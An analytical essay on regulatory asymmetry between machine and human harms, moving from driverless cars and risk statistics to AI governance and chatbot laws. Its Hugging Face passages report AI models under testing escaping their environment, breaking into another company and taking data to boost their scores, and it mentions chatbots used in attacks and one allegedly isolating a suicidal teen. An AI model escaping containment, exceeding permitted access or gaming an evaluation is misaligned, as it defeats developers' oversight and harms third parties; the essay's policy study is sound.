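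Congress expected the old boilers to retire after about 30 years, but more than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, allowing for differences between the boilers and in state rules. It found that exemption led owners to run a boiler about 800 more hours a year and made it 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive each year. Without the exemption, the older boilers would have emitted 1.6 million fewer tons of sulfur dioxide in 1998, out of 5.2 million. The researchers roughly estimated that the extra pollution caused up to $65 billion in damage that year. The damage fell later as other rules tightened.

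*Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found weaker effects. It examined whether owners neglected old plants for fear that improvements would end the exemption, and found some evidence that they invested less but no discernible effect on how the plants operated. The size of the harm is therefore open to dispute, but the rules do treat old and new plants unequally.

There were reasons other than fear for the exemption for old plants. Adding a scrubber to an old plant can cost more than including one in a new design, and owners who followed the rules when they built a plant can fairly object if the rules change. Regional politics may have mattered too. The economist Robert Crandall suggested that older industrial states used such rules against competitors in the growing South and West.

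Coal is one example of a wider pattern. *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005) describes stricter rules for later entrants as a common feature of American regulation, and Bialek and colleagues list examples in building codes, car safety and water treatment. New houses have to meet the current code, although hardly anyone fears them more than old ones, so the law can evidently favor old hazards without public dread of new ones.

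Dread may still have an effect. After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered changes at reactors already running as well as at new ones. Dread and the accident's value as a warning can explain that, but a tendency to protect old hazards can't.

New technologies aren't always screened before use. Electric scooters appeared on many city sidewalks in 2018 before officials had written rules for them. Tesla's driver assistance was also new, but it needs no driverless permit. Someone who distrusted machines would have reason to distrust both driver assistance and driverless cars, so their different treatment seems to come from the law. But the law may reflect distrust of machines, since California's legislature called for special rules for driverless cars in 2012, years before any company offered the public rides in one.

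## Whether unequal treatment can be justified

Even if we knew exactly what caused the asymmetry, we would still have to ask whether it is wrong. The argument that it is wrong has two premises:

1. A death is equally bad whatever causes it.
2. Regulators should minimize expected deaths.

If both are true, hazards with equal expected deaths seem to deserve equal treatment.

A regulator who wants as few deaths as possible has reason to spend up to the same amount to prevent each death, but not to apply the same rules to each hazard. Suppose two hazards each kill 100 people a year, and halving the deaths would cost $10 million for the first and $10 billion for the second. The regulator will start with the first hazard and may never get to the second. Similarly, an order to fix one company's self-driving software may be stricter than anything human drivers face and still be a cheap way to save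 lives. Taking all the company's cars off the road is harder to defend if people then drive those miles themselves and crash more often.

### Consent and fairness

Two deaths can be equally bad for the people who die even if one also involves a wrong. A skier who dies in an avalanche chose that risk, but someone who dies from a factory's fumes may not have chosen the risk or gained anything from the factory.

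Expected deaths also leave out how people share a risk. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, discuss an example from the economist Peter Diamond, in which a coin toss decides what happens to two people. Here they are Ann and Bob:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die | 1 |
| Fair draw | Bob dies | Ann dies | 1 |
| Fixed victim | Bob dies | Bob dies | 1 |

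Bob has a strong complaint about the last arrangement, because he dies however the coin lands. He would have an even chance of surviving under either of the others.

In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) finds a milder version of this problem in a patent for driverless cars. A car driving between a large truck and a small car would move slightly toward the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage. This might reduce the total harm, but it shifts risk from truck drivers to the drivers of small cars without anyone's consent. Similarly, if a driverless car had to hit one of two motorcyclists and considered only their chances of survival, it would always hit the one wearing a helmet.

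These are good reasons to look at who bears a risk, but they don't generally favor human drivers over driverless cars, because pedestrians haven't agreed to the risk from either. Pedestrians also seem to be safer when driverless cars replace human drivers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that Waymo's advantage over human drivers is larger for pedestrians and cyclists. The lack of consent matters most where driverless cars may increase someone's risk, as they might for road workers, and it supports strict rules in those places.

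### Fear as a cost

Fear is unpleasant, and it can make people give up things they value, such as letting their children walk to school. A regulator who looks only at expected deaths gives fear no weight. In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) raises the possibility that what matters is whether people are frightened, not whether they have the facts right, though he concludes that actual risk usually matters more.

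The cost of fear could be large compared with the benefits of a small fleet. In the earlier example of a city where robotaxis did 1 percent of the driving, the safety gain was worth about $13 a year to each resident. Suppose the average resident would pay $20 a year to avoid worrying about the cars. The cars would then fail a cost-benefit analysis that included only safety and fear, even though they saved lives.

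Fear is a poor basis for a lasting rule. It can fade as people get used to a technology, as seems to have happened with driverless cars in San Francisco, while the cars would go on preventing crashes. A ban may even increase fear by suggesting that the cars are dangerous. If regulators blocked products because people feared them, competitors would have a reason to spread fear. Accurate information or a gradual introduction might reduce fear with fewer deaths than a ban.

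### Many deaths at once

One accident with 100 deaths naturally seems worse than 100 accidents with one death each. Rheinberger and Treich call this attitude catastrophe aversion. More precisely, it means that when two risks have the same expected deaths, one prefers the risk whose possible death tolls are less spread out. A catastrophe-averse person would choose the fair draw for Ann and Bob over the shared fate, because the draw rules out losing both.

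Whether it is better to concentrate a risk or spread it out may depend on who would die. The US president and vice president don't fly together, because the country needs one of them to survive. But Thomas Schelling pointed out that a family of four might sensibly prefer to share a plane. Flying together doesn't change anyone's chance of surviving, and it greatly reduces the chance that some of them will have to mourn the others.

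Most people do not seem to be catastrophe averse when researchers ask them to choose between risks to life. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of these choices. People preferred the more catastrophic option in 13 of them and were catastrophe averse in three. The other three were mixed. One study asked 222 people about accidents on the London Underground. Twenty percent thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse.

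In another study, Rheinberger assumed that people judge a road accident by the number of deaths raised to some power, and estimated that power at 0.84. An accident that killed six people would then count for only as much as

$$6^{0.84} \approx 4.5$$

separate deaths. A study of nuclear accidents, by contrast, did find catastrophe aversion, perhaps because people dread them more.

This evidence is limited because all the choices were hypothetical, and some may reflect people's views about fairness more than their views about catastrophes. In one study, 53 people decided how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could leave everyone with a 10 percent risk of dying, or leave half the islanders with a 5 percent risk and the other half with a 15 percent risk. Ten islanders would die on average either way. All but one participant chose equal risks. That option makes the number of deaths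 slightly more variable, but they probably chose it because it seemed fairer.

Wording also affects which risks people accept. When Tversky and Kahneman described two programs against a disease in terms of lives saved, 72 percent of participants chose a guaranteed outcome over a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. When they described the programs in terms of deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble.

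Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral about catastrophes because it counts only expected deaths. Some European countries also limit how often accidents of a given size may happen. Such a limit is catastrophe averse if an accident with ten times as many deaths must be more than ten times as rare. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little basis in theory.

Catastrophe aversion is easier to defend for disasters large enough to damage society itself. Rheinberger and Treich cite an example of Sunstein's in which one danger will certainly kill 200 people and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. The expected deaths are the same, but Sunstein would deal with the second danger first. A country that lost most of its people might also lose its government and hospitals, which would cause further deaths.

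Robotaxis are far from that scale. With today's fleets of a few thousand cars, even a fault that affected a whole fleet at once would probably kill fewer people than die on American roads in an ordinary month. The argument would be stronger if most cars in the country ran the same software.

### Expert judgment and public values

Citizens may also want regulators to consider more than expected deaths, and in a democracy regulators should give those wishes some weight, though Sunstein and Slovic disagree about how much.

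In the late 1980s, the EPA compared the public's views of environmental risks with those of its own experts. The public's main health concerns included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, which the experts didn't rank at all. The public worried least about indoor air pollution and radon, which the experts ranked high. The agency noted that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's priorities rather than its experts'. Sunstein thinks regulators should generally follow the evidence in such cases and try to correct the public's mistakes.

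Slovic thinks laypeople have a richer idea of risk than experts do, because they consider whether a risk is voluntary, controllable and fairly shared as well as how many people it kills. Joe Biden, then a senator, made a similar point at a Supreme Court confirmation hearing in 1994. He said Americans knew that coal dust killed more people than nuclear power but feared nuclear power more. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values.

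Sunstein doubts that people know the facts. In Slovic's own research, participants made large mistakes about how many people various hazards kill, which could explain much of their disagreement with experts. Researchers also gave participants a list of traits on which to rate hazards, such as dread and control, and participants didn't bring up these traits themselves. The traits also don't explain some of the rankings. Out of 90 hazards, smoking ranked ninth and marijuana 85th, although people choose to use both.

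According to Sunstein, people also tend to overlook the drawbacks of removing a hazard. He borrows an example from the political scientist Howard Margolis. Parents in New York demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, although experts thought the risk was small. When the work closed the schools for weeks, the parents turned against it.

Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, reply that a real commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing such views as errors of reasoning. Kahan and colleagues object that expert cost-benefit analysis separates the law from people's ideas of a good society, but they concede that this separation may be the best argument for such analysis, since it can keep divisive cultural conflicts out of the law. They would like procedures that are both rational and respectful of different worldviews, but admit that designing them is difficult.

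The two sides partly agree. Sunstein accepts that regulators can reasonably give special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid, cause unusual suffering or mainly threaten children. He would also take account of values the public still holds after reflection. Experts have biases too. Toxicologists who work for industry are more optimistic about chemicals than those who work for governments or universities, which is a good reason to want independent checks on Waymo's figures.

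One practical test is whether people would still object if they had accurate information. If people oppose Waymo's cars only because they think the cars injure more people than human drivers do, regulators should correct the mistake instead of writing it into a rule. People who object to surveillance or job losses could still object whatever the crash data showed. But a stricter safety standard is a poor response to those objections, because it would not protect anyone's privacy or help drivers find other work.

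### What an early failure reveals

A better defense of stricter treatment accepts both premises of the argument against it. Even regulators who care only about expected deaths should respond more strongly to an early failure of a new system than to a familiar harm, because the failure is evidence about how many people the system will kill.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a new fleet will cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the human rate of 1.10. There is also a 10 percent chance that its software has a hidden fault, in which case it will cause 5. The expected rate is

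$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.95$$

deaths per 100 million miles. This is below the human rate, so a regulator should let the fleet start.

Then one person dies in the first 20 million miles. The probability of exactly one death over that distance is about 9 percent without the fault and 37 percent with it. By Bayes' rule, which tells us how to revise a probability in light of new evidence, the chance of a fault rises from 10 percent to

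$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.37}{0.1 \times 0.37 + 0.9 \times 0.09} \approx 31 \text{ percent}$$

After a single death, the fleet's expected rate has risen from below the human rate to well above it, at about 1.9 deaths per 100 million miles. Stopping the fleet until engineers find the cause could therefore save lives.

An early death caused by a self-driving car can change estimates of the technology's danger more than a death caused by a human driver can, because decades of statistics have already shown how dangerous human drivers are. Investigating an early failure in a self-driving car is also more worthwhile, because the fleet shares its software and one correction can fix every car.

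Airbags show that a technology can improve after early failures. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite an estimate that airbags had killed 320 people by 2009, some of them because they were sitting in the wrong position. Engineers changed the designs to reduce the danger. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 American lives from 1975 to 2017. Investigators were right to give airbag deaths special attention, but banning airbags would have caused far more deaths than it prevented.

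This defense does not require a regulator to block a technology until its makers prove it safe. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Sunstein objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strict rule like this would forbid every option, since doing nothing is risky too. A regulator who revises risk estimates as evidence comes in avoids this problem and can also tell when to stop being especially cautious.

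### When the uncertainty runs out

If the same fleet reaches 271 million miles with only two deaths, the chance that the fault exists falls below 1 in 10,000, because a fleet with the fault would have caused about 14. A third death would still leave that chance below 1 in 1,000. Investigators should look into that death, but it would no longer be a good reason to stop the whole fleet.

Real regulators have to consider more than two possibilities, so they need more miles of driving data. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet would need for 95 percent confidence, using the 2013 rates for human drivers of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

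| What the fleet has to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human one, if it has no deaths or injuries at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Its rate is lower than the human one, if it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

With the mileage in the last row, the fleet would have an 80 percent chance of passing the test. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are enough for injuries on this measure, but not for deaths.

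A fleet that is much safer than human drivers can show it sooner. If $\lambda_0$ is the human death rate per mile and $\lambda_1$ is the fleet's, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the last row is

$$n = \lambda_1 \left( \frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1} \right)^2$$

The two numbers on top come from the 95 percent confidence and the 80 percent chance of passing. A fleet with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles. At its average pace from the beginning of 2025 to June 2026, Waymo would reach that total in roughly six years, or sooner if its fleet kept growing. IIHS notes that Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix alone rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024.

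This defense therefore mostly no longer applies to injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates, but it still applies to deaths, freeways and snowy cities. It also still applies to other companies, because they have published too little mileage data.

A major software update also brings back some of the uncertainty, since miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. Past crash rates can't predict fleet-wide failures in an emergency, and plans and drills would help more with those than a higher standard for everyday driving.

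### The price of a safety premium

A regulator might require driverless cars to appear five times as safe as human drivers because the estimate of their safety could be badly wrong. That margin should shrink as the cars drive more miles and the estimate becomes more reliable. A permanent margin, like the four to five times that some surveys imply, is harder to justify because it leads to more deaths by keeping safer cars off the road, even when nobody doubts the estimate.

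Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths over a certain distance and driverless cars would cause 21. A regulator that required the cars to be five times as safe as human drivers would keep them off the road, because the limit would be 20 deaths. That decision would prevent 21 deaths caused by machines and allow 100 caused by people, or almost five for each machine death prevented. If the cars were only twice as safe as people, the ratio would be two to one. Under the tenfold standard that Families for Safe Streets has proposed, it could be almost ten to one.

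Counting a machine death as five ordinary ones also means valuing its prevention at 5 × $14.2 million, or $71 million. Other premiums have been much smaller. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's short-lived guidance only doubled the value of a child's life. Sunstein notes that in an analysis of arsenic, the EPA tested the effect of adding 7 percent because exposure was involuntary and hard to control. The same addition here would raise the value to $15.2 million. Concerns about consent and control may justify some premium, but it is hard to see how they could justify one of 400 percent.

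A high standard might encourage companies to improve their cars faster. But the cars improve partly through driving, so a standard that kept them off public roads could slow their improvement.

### Introducing the cars before they are nearly perfect

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model for weighing small risks in the short term against larger gains later. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), they used it to examine 500 possible futures. (RAND is a nonprofit research organization.) Introducing driverless cars earlier saved more lives in the long term in all 500, and in the near term in most. The article compares two of these futures:

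| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First year on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety in that year | 10 percent safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they cover 80 percent of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison, but the assumptions favor early release. The early cars also become nearly perfect, or about 90 percent safer than human drivers, by 2035, five years before the late ones go on sale. The only advantage of waiting is therefore that people adopt the cars faster once they are available. The estimate also depends on steady adoption, with no crash that turns the public against the cars.

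Neither of the model's scenarios has happened. Consumers couldn't buy a driverless car in 2020, and when Waymo expanded its robotaxi service, its cars already seemed to be much more than 10 percent safer, at least for injuries. The real choice may therefore be less stark than the model's.

Kalra's spouse had worked on Google's driverless car project and was president of Nuro, another driverless car company, when the study came out. RAND says neither he nor the companies influenced the study. Kalra did not recommend introducing the cars as soon as they were slightly better than the average driver. She warned that a backlash against one crash could stop the whole industry, and thought the right time was probably between the two cases.

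### How long a backlash would cancel the gain

A rough calculation shows how serious that backlash would have to be. Take the 36,640 road deaths projected for 2025 and suppose that driverless cars replace a typical 10 percent of human driving. Those miles would otherwise bring 3,664 deaths a year. If the cars have half the human risk, introducing them two years early saves

$$2 \times 3{,}664 \times 0.5 \approx 3{,}660 \text{ lives}$$

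If they later reduce the risk by 75 percent, they save about 2,750 lives a year. A ban at that stage would cancel the gain from the early start if it lasted longer than

$$\frac{3{,}660}{2{,}750} \approx 1.3 \text{ years}$$

The important quantity is the expected length of the ban. For example, if starting early made a ten-year ban 13 percentage points more likely, it would add 1.3 years to the expected length.

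The answer doesn't depend on the 10 percent share as long as the share is the same in both periods. But early fleets drive much less than that. Ten percent of American driving is about 330 billion miles a year, more than 1,000 times the total distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. If the cars covered only 1 percent of miles in the two early years and 10 percent later, the early start would save about 370 lives, and a seven-week ban would cancel that gain.

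However, starting early may also bring later stages forward. If the cars reach each one two years sooner, the eventual gain is two more years at the higher level of safety, or about 5,500 lives. A ban would then have to last two years to cancel that gain. Most of the benefit of starting early would come from faster learning and growth, not from the few people the first cars saved.

So far, the strongest reactions to crashes have fallen mainly on the company involved. Uber and Cruise stopped their driverless programs for a time, but Waymo kept expanding, and most San Franciscans supported driverless service within two years of the Cruise crash. A software fault that killed many people in one day might well lead to a longer and wider ban. Therefore, even a regulator who gives no weight to fear has reason to be stricter about faults that could affect a whole fleet than about ordinary crashes.

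## Whether AI governance should accept, correct or exploit the asymmetry

Governments regulating AI can accept the asymmetry and set stricter standards for machines, or correct it with offsetting rules. Officials and advocates can also exploit it by using the reaction to a memorable harm to win support for rules they want for other reasons. Which response makes sense depends partly on the kind of harm.

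### Missing jobs, named deaths and a breach

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). Their researchers think AI may be one cause. If so, the harm is diffuse, because most of the people affected were never hired, rather than laid off, and hardly any of them could say that AI was the reason.

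The estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. The gap is about 4.5 percent of the 33.4 million jobs that the trend predicts. If growth had been going to slow by just 0.3 percentage points a year after 2019 anyway, nearly half of the gap would disappear. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services, both vulnerable to AI, led October's job openings.

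Some deaths linked to chatbots have received far more attention than the missing jobs. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Both families sued. In each case, responsibility falls on one party and the public knows the victim's name, though nobody could have identified the victim beforehand.

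The third class is catastrophes without precedent, such as an AI system that escapes its developers' control and kills many people. The nearest example so far, in which nobody died, occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how the models found an unknown flaw in a service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have material related to the test, so they broke into its systems and took information that improved their scores. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets.

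### Harms without a human benchmark

A regulator can compare a driverless car's crashes per mile with those of human drivers on the same roads. Many uses of AI have no such human benchmark. If a teenager tells a chatbot that he wants to die, it is unclear whether a regulator should compare the chatbot's answer with a therapist's, a friend's or a search engine's, or compare the outcome with what would have happened if he had talked to nobody.

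The number of suicides linked to AI companions is weak evidence of how many the chatbots caused. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, about half of American teenagers said they used AI companions regularly. More than 2,000 Americans under 20 die by suicide in a typical year. If the chatbots had no effect and regular users were as likely to die by suicide as other teenagers, about 1,000 of those deaths would still involve a regular user.

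A transcript can reveal more about a particular case. The Raines' lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family, which would be a serious failure even if it were rare. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. A regulator can require a company to fix such a failure without first estimating how many lives the fix will save, but it would need such an estimate to decide whether to withdraw the product.

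Findings about driverless cars may not carry over to other kinds of AI, because some harms have no human benchmark. Employment has none, because the missing jobs are a gap between what happened and what a trend predicted. An unprecedented catastrophe has no record of human performance or of accidents. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on attitudes to AI, of which only ten were about autonomous vehicles. People tended to support AI that helps human experts, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more skeptical when it replaced human judgment or threatened their rights.

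### Requiring machines to beat people by a margin

One way to accept the asymmetry is to require machines to be safer than humans by a set margin. Britain's standard for driverless cars requires a small margin by comparing them with careful and competent drivers rather than average ones. Conner proposes a stricter rule that would first require cars to be ten times safer than human drivers, then rise over time toward a hundred times.

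The multiple is the harder half of Conner's rule to defend, because a permanent margin can keep safer machines out of use. The other half requires that cars never be worse than people in any condition they operate in, so a company couldn't use excellent results on sunny streets to make up for poor ones in snow. This half is more useful outside driving. For example, a chatbot that answered most health questions better than a doctor could still be dangerous for people in a mental health crisis, and its average score would not show this.

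Testing groups of users separately requires more data, and if regulators divide the test conditions finely enough, almost any product will, by chance, seem to perform worse than people do in at least one condition. A workable rule would specify in advance a few groups or conditions in which failures do the most damage.

### The June 2026 restrictions on advanced models

The other way to accept the asymmetry is to screen new models before the public can use them. According to *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. No AI model had caused mass deaths by then. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, dates the order against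 Anthropic to June 12 and the models' return to July 1. It argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, even though an executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

There is a good case for acting before anyone gets hurt. If a model helps criminals find flaws in thousands of computer systems, they will keep what they learned even if the model is later withdrawn. Regulators usually wait for accident data, and a catastrophe that has never happened has produced none. Quick screening causes little disruption, and Anthropic's models were unavailable for only 19 days.

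The main objection to the June restrictions is how the government imposed them. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign adversaries, not to certify that products are safe. Klonick cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who calls them a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems. A company can't prepare for a test if it doesn't know the standard, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are responding to danger or to politics. Delay also keeps the models from people who would use them to fix software.

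The restrictions also covered only part of the danger. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose release OpenAI had delayed, was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face the next month. It did so during an internal test, which a limit on public release does not cover. Screening before release is easiest to defend when officials publish the criteria, set a deadline for deciding, let companies appeal and examine how companies test models internally. The June screening did not clearly meet any of these conditions.

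### Four ways to correct the asymmetry

Rules can offset the asymmetry by making scattered and unprecedented harms easier to see, and by limiting how strongly officials react to a single memorable harm.

Regulators could require companies to report incidents together with the amount of use and, where possible, a human benchmark. Waymo voluntarily publishes this kind of comparison, but no known AI law requires one. From July 2027, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. They won't have to report how many people used the chatbots or how many conversations they had, so the reports alone won't be enough to calculate a rate. Federal crash reports for driverless cars also lack usage figures.

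Reports about possible catastrophes should also cover near misses. Booth writes that California and New York require large AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face breach. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, says the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, and blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker final text. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms, but there are so few catastrophes to learn from that near misses are among the best evidence available.

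A second design is to decide in advance what will trigger a suspension. Medical researchers already do this. In 1989, an American trial stopped giving patients two drugs for irregular heartbeats after 56 of the 730 people taking them had died, against 22 of 725 on a placebo. The board overseeing the trial had set a threshold for harm beforehand. Doctors had been prescribing the drugs widely, so the rule helped expose a routine danger that nobody could see from individual deaths.

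A similar rule could work for chatbots. Suppose that testers hold 10,000 scripted conversations in which they pose as teenagers at risk, and the law allows the chatbot to give a dangerous answer in 1 of every 1,000. A chatbot that just meets the standard would average 10 failures. If the law suspends its use by minors at 20 failures, then, treating failures as independent,

$$P(20 \text{ or more} \mid 10 \text{ expected}) \approx 0.3 \text{ percent}$$

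$$P(20 \text{ or more} \mid 30 \text{ expected}) \approx 98 \text{ percent}$$

The rule would rarely suspend an acceptable chatbot but would nearly always suspend one that failed three times as often as allowed. It would also apply equally to companies in the headlines and obscure ones. But scripts can't cover everything real teenagers say, so officials would still need the power to act on unexpected failures. No AI law is known to contain a numerical trigger like this.

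Regulators can also count the harms a technology prevents, as NHTSA does when it estimates the lives that airbags save. No such official count is known for chatbots. In a 2024 study, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and 3 percent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The study had no control group, so it doesn't show that the chatbot prevented any deaths. But a regulator who counted only the deaths linked to chatbots would leave out this possible benefit. Companies could measure it better by giving a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and comparing them with the rest.

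The last design is to pay for work on harms that attract little attention. Britain gave the body that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, largely to study dangers from advanced models before they caused mass harm. Work on diffuse harms, such as lost jobs, would include collecting data on them. New York State asks employers who file notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason, but those notices don't cover people whom employers never hired. A bill that Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced in November 2025 would also make large employers report jobs they left unfilled because of AI. Employers may not know or admit that AI was the reason, so governments would also need independent studies of hiring.

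### The argument for using memorable events

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes perhaps the clearest argument for exploiting the asymmetry. It starts from polls in which most people favor regulating AI but rank it well below other problems. The paper argues that when voters don't care much about an issue, lobbyists and officials decide it. Vivid stories can make voters care, and legislators may then also adopt measures against catastrophe.

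The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which stories are persuasive. They wrote 18 messages on six themes, showed each person four at a time, and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst. The researchers also note that internet searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero until news of AI-related suicides spread in late August 2025.

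These results support the use of stories less clearly than they seem to. People who choose a message in a survey may not call a legislator, and focus group participants who worried about their jobs rarely saw the problem as political. The most successful theme was a diffuse harm with no famous victim, which suggests that people respond to what could affect them personally, whether or not they can picture a particular case. The survey also didn't test the last step of the argument, that concern about jobs or children leads to rules against catastrophe.

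A real incident may persuade people where experts' warnings don't. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups. In July, participants heard that leaders of AI companies had warned of catastrophe, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, participants heard instead about the Hugging Face breach, which was new to most of them, and catastrophe began to seem plausible to people who had doubted it.

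Engagious gives no figures, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the story may not be the only cause of the change. In the first round, both participants who worried about catastrophe and those who didn't had supported the six policies Engagious tested. The story therefore seems to have changed people's beliefs more than which rules they wanted.

Advocates can use an event only if they have a proposal ready. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had caused the Hugging Face breach. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated July 13, before either company had disclosed anything. The bill would require large developers to report certain incidents and to keep the ability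 to shut down their most powerful models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Another group of House members soon proposed independent security audits, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Neither bill is known to have become law.

The harm an incident does seems to be a poor guide to how much attention it gets. In August 2026, Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* listed earlier incidents that could have served as warnings. In one, between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. That attack did far more damage than the Hugging Face breach but drew much less reaction in Washington. The essay suggests that the Hugging Face breach stood out partly because OpenAI itself stressed its importance. It concludes that advocates should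 "engineer" warning shots, which means building systems that bring serious incidents to officials' attention, not causing or inventing them.

### From two deaths to a California law

California's companion chatbot law shows what this approach can achieve. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced it as Senate Bill 243 in January 2025, three months after Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI. Garcia campaigned for the bill. The state senate had already passed it when Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August, so his death can't have prompted the bill, though the publicity may have helped it through the assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York had adopted a narrower law on AI companions in May 2025.

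The California law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- have a procedure for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users at risk to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
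- take reasonable steps to keep it from showing those minors sexually explicit images

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The law's special duties toward minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, and companies don't have to check. The law also exempts customer service bots, many video game characters and some voice assistants. Earlier versions would have required outside audits and banned reward schemes that encourage compulsive use, but legislators removed both provisions. On the day he signed the law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, saying it could lead to a total ban on minors using them.

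Some of the law's provisions might not have helped the two boys whose deaths made it famous. Character.AI already displayed a notice that its characters' statements were made up, and OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. The duty to prevent harmful content more directly addresses what the families allege, and the right to sue gives companies a reason to comply. Still, stories about named victims can get a law passed without ensuring that it contains the most effective measures, because legislators can satisfy public demand for action with a weak bill as well as a strong one.

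The law also doesn't support the last step in Trippenbach and colleagues' argument, because it grew out of public anger about chatbots and children and addresses that issue rather than catastrophe.

### Objections to exploiting events

Klonick supports regulation but opposes the rush to regulate after the Hugging Face breach. She argues that the breach revealed a company that had lowered its safeguards and built a faulty test environment, with no outside oversight and no clear liability. OpenAI instead described its failure as proof of how powerful its models were, which she says leads lawmakers toward kill switches. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to others. She also warns that laws are hard to replace, citing the rules that led to cookie notices on websites.

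She is right that a shutdown power alone would not have kept the models inside their test environment. But the Kill Switch bill also includes incident reporting, the first item on her list, and its sponsors drafted it before they knew about the breach. One reason to have a proposal ready is that a proposal written in advance is less likely to fit only the latest event.

The same event can build support for some of her preferred rules. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for the damage their systems cause (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). People can support liability whether they see the breach as a sign of catastrophe or as ordinary negligence. But liability would deter a catastrophe less than it deters smaller harms, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

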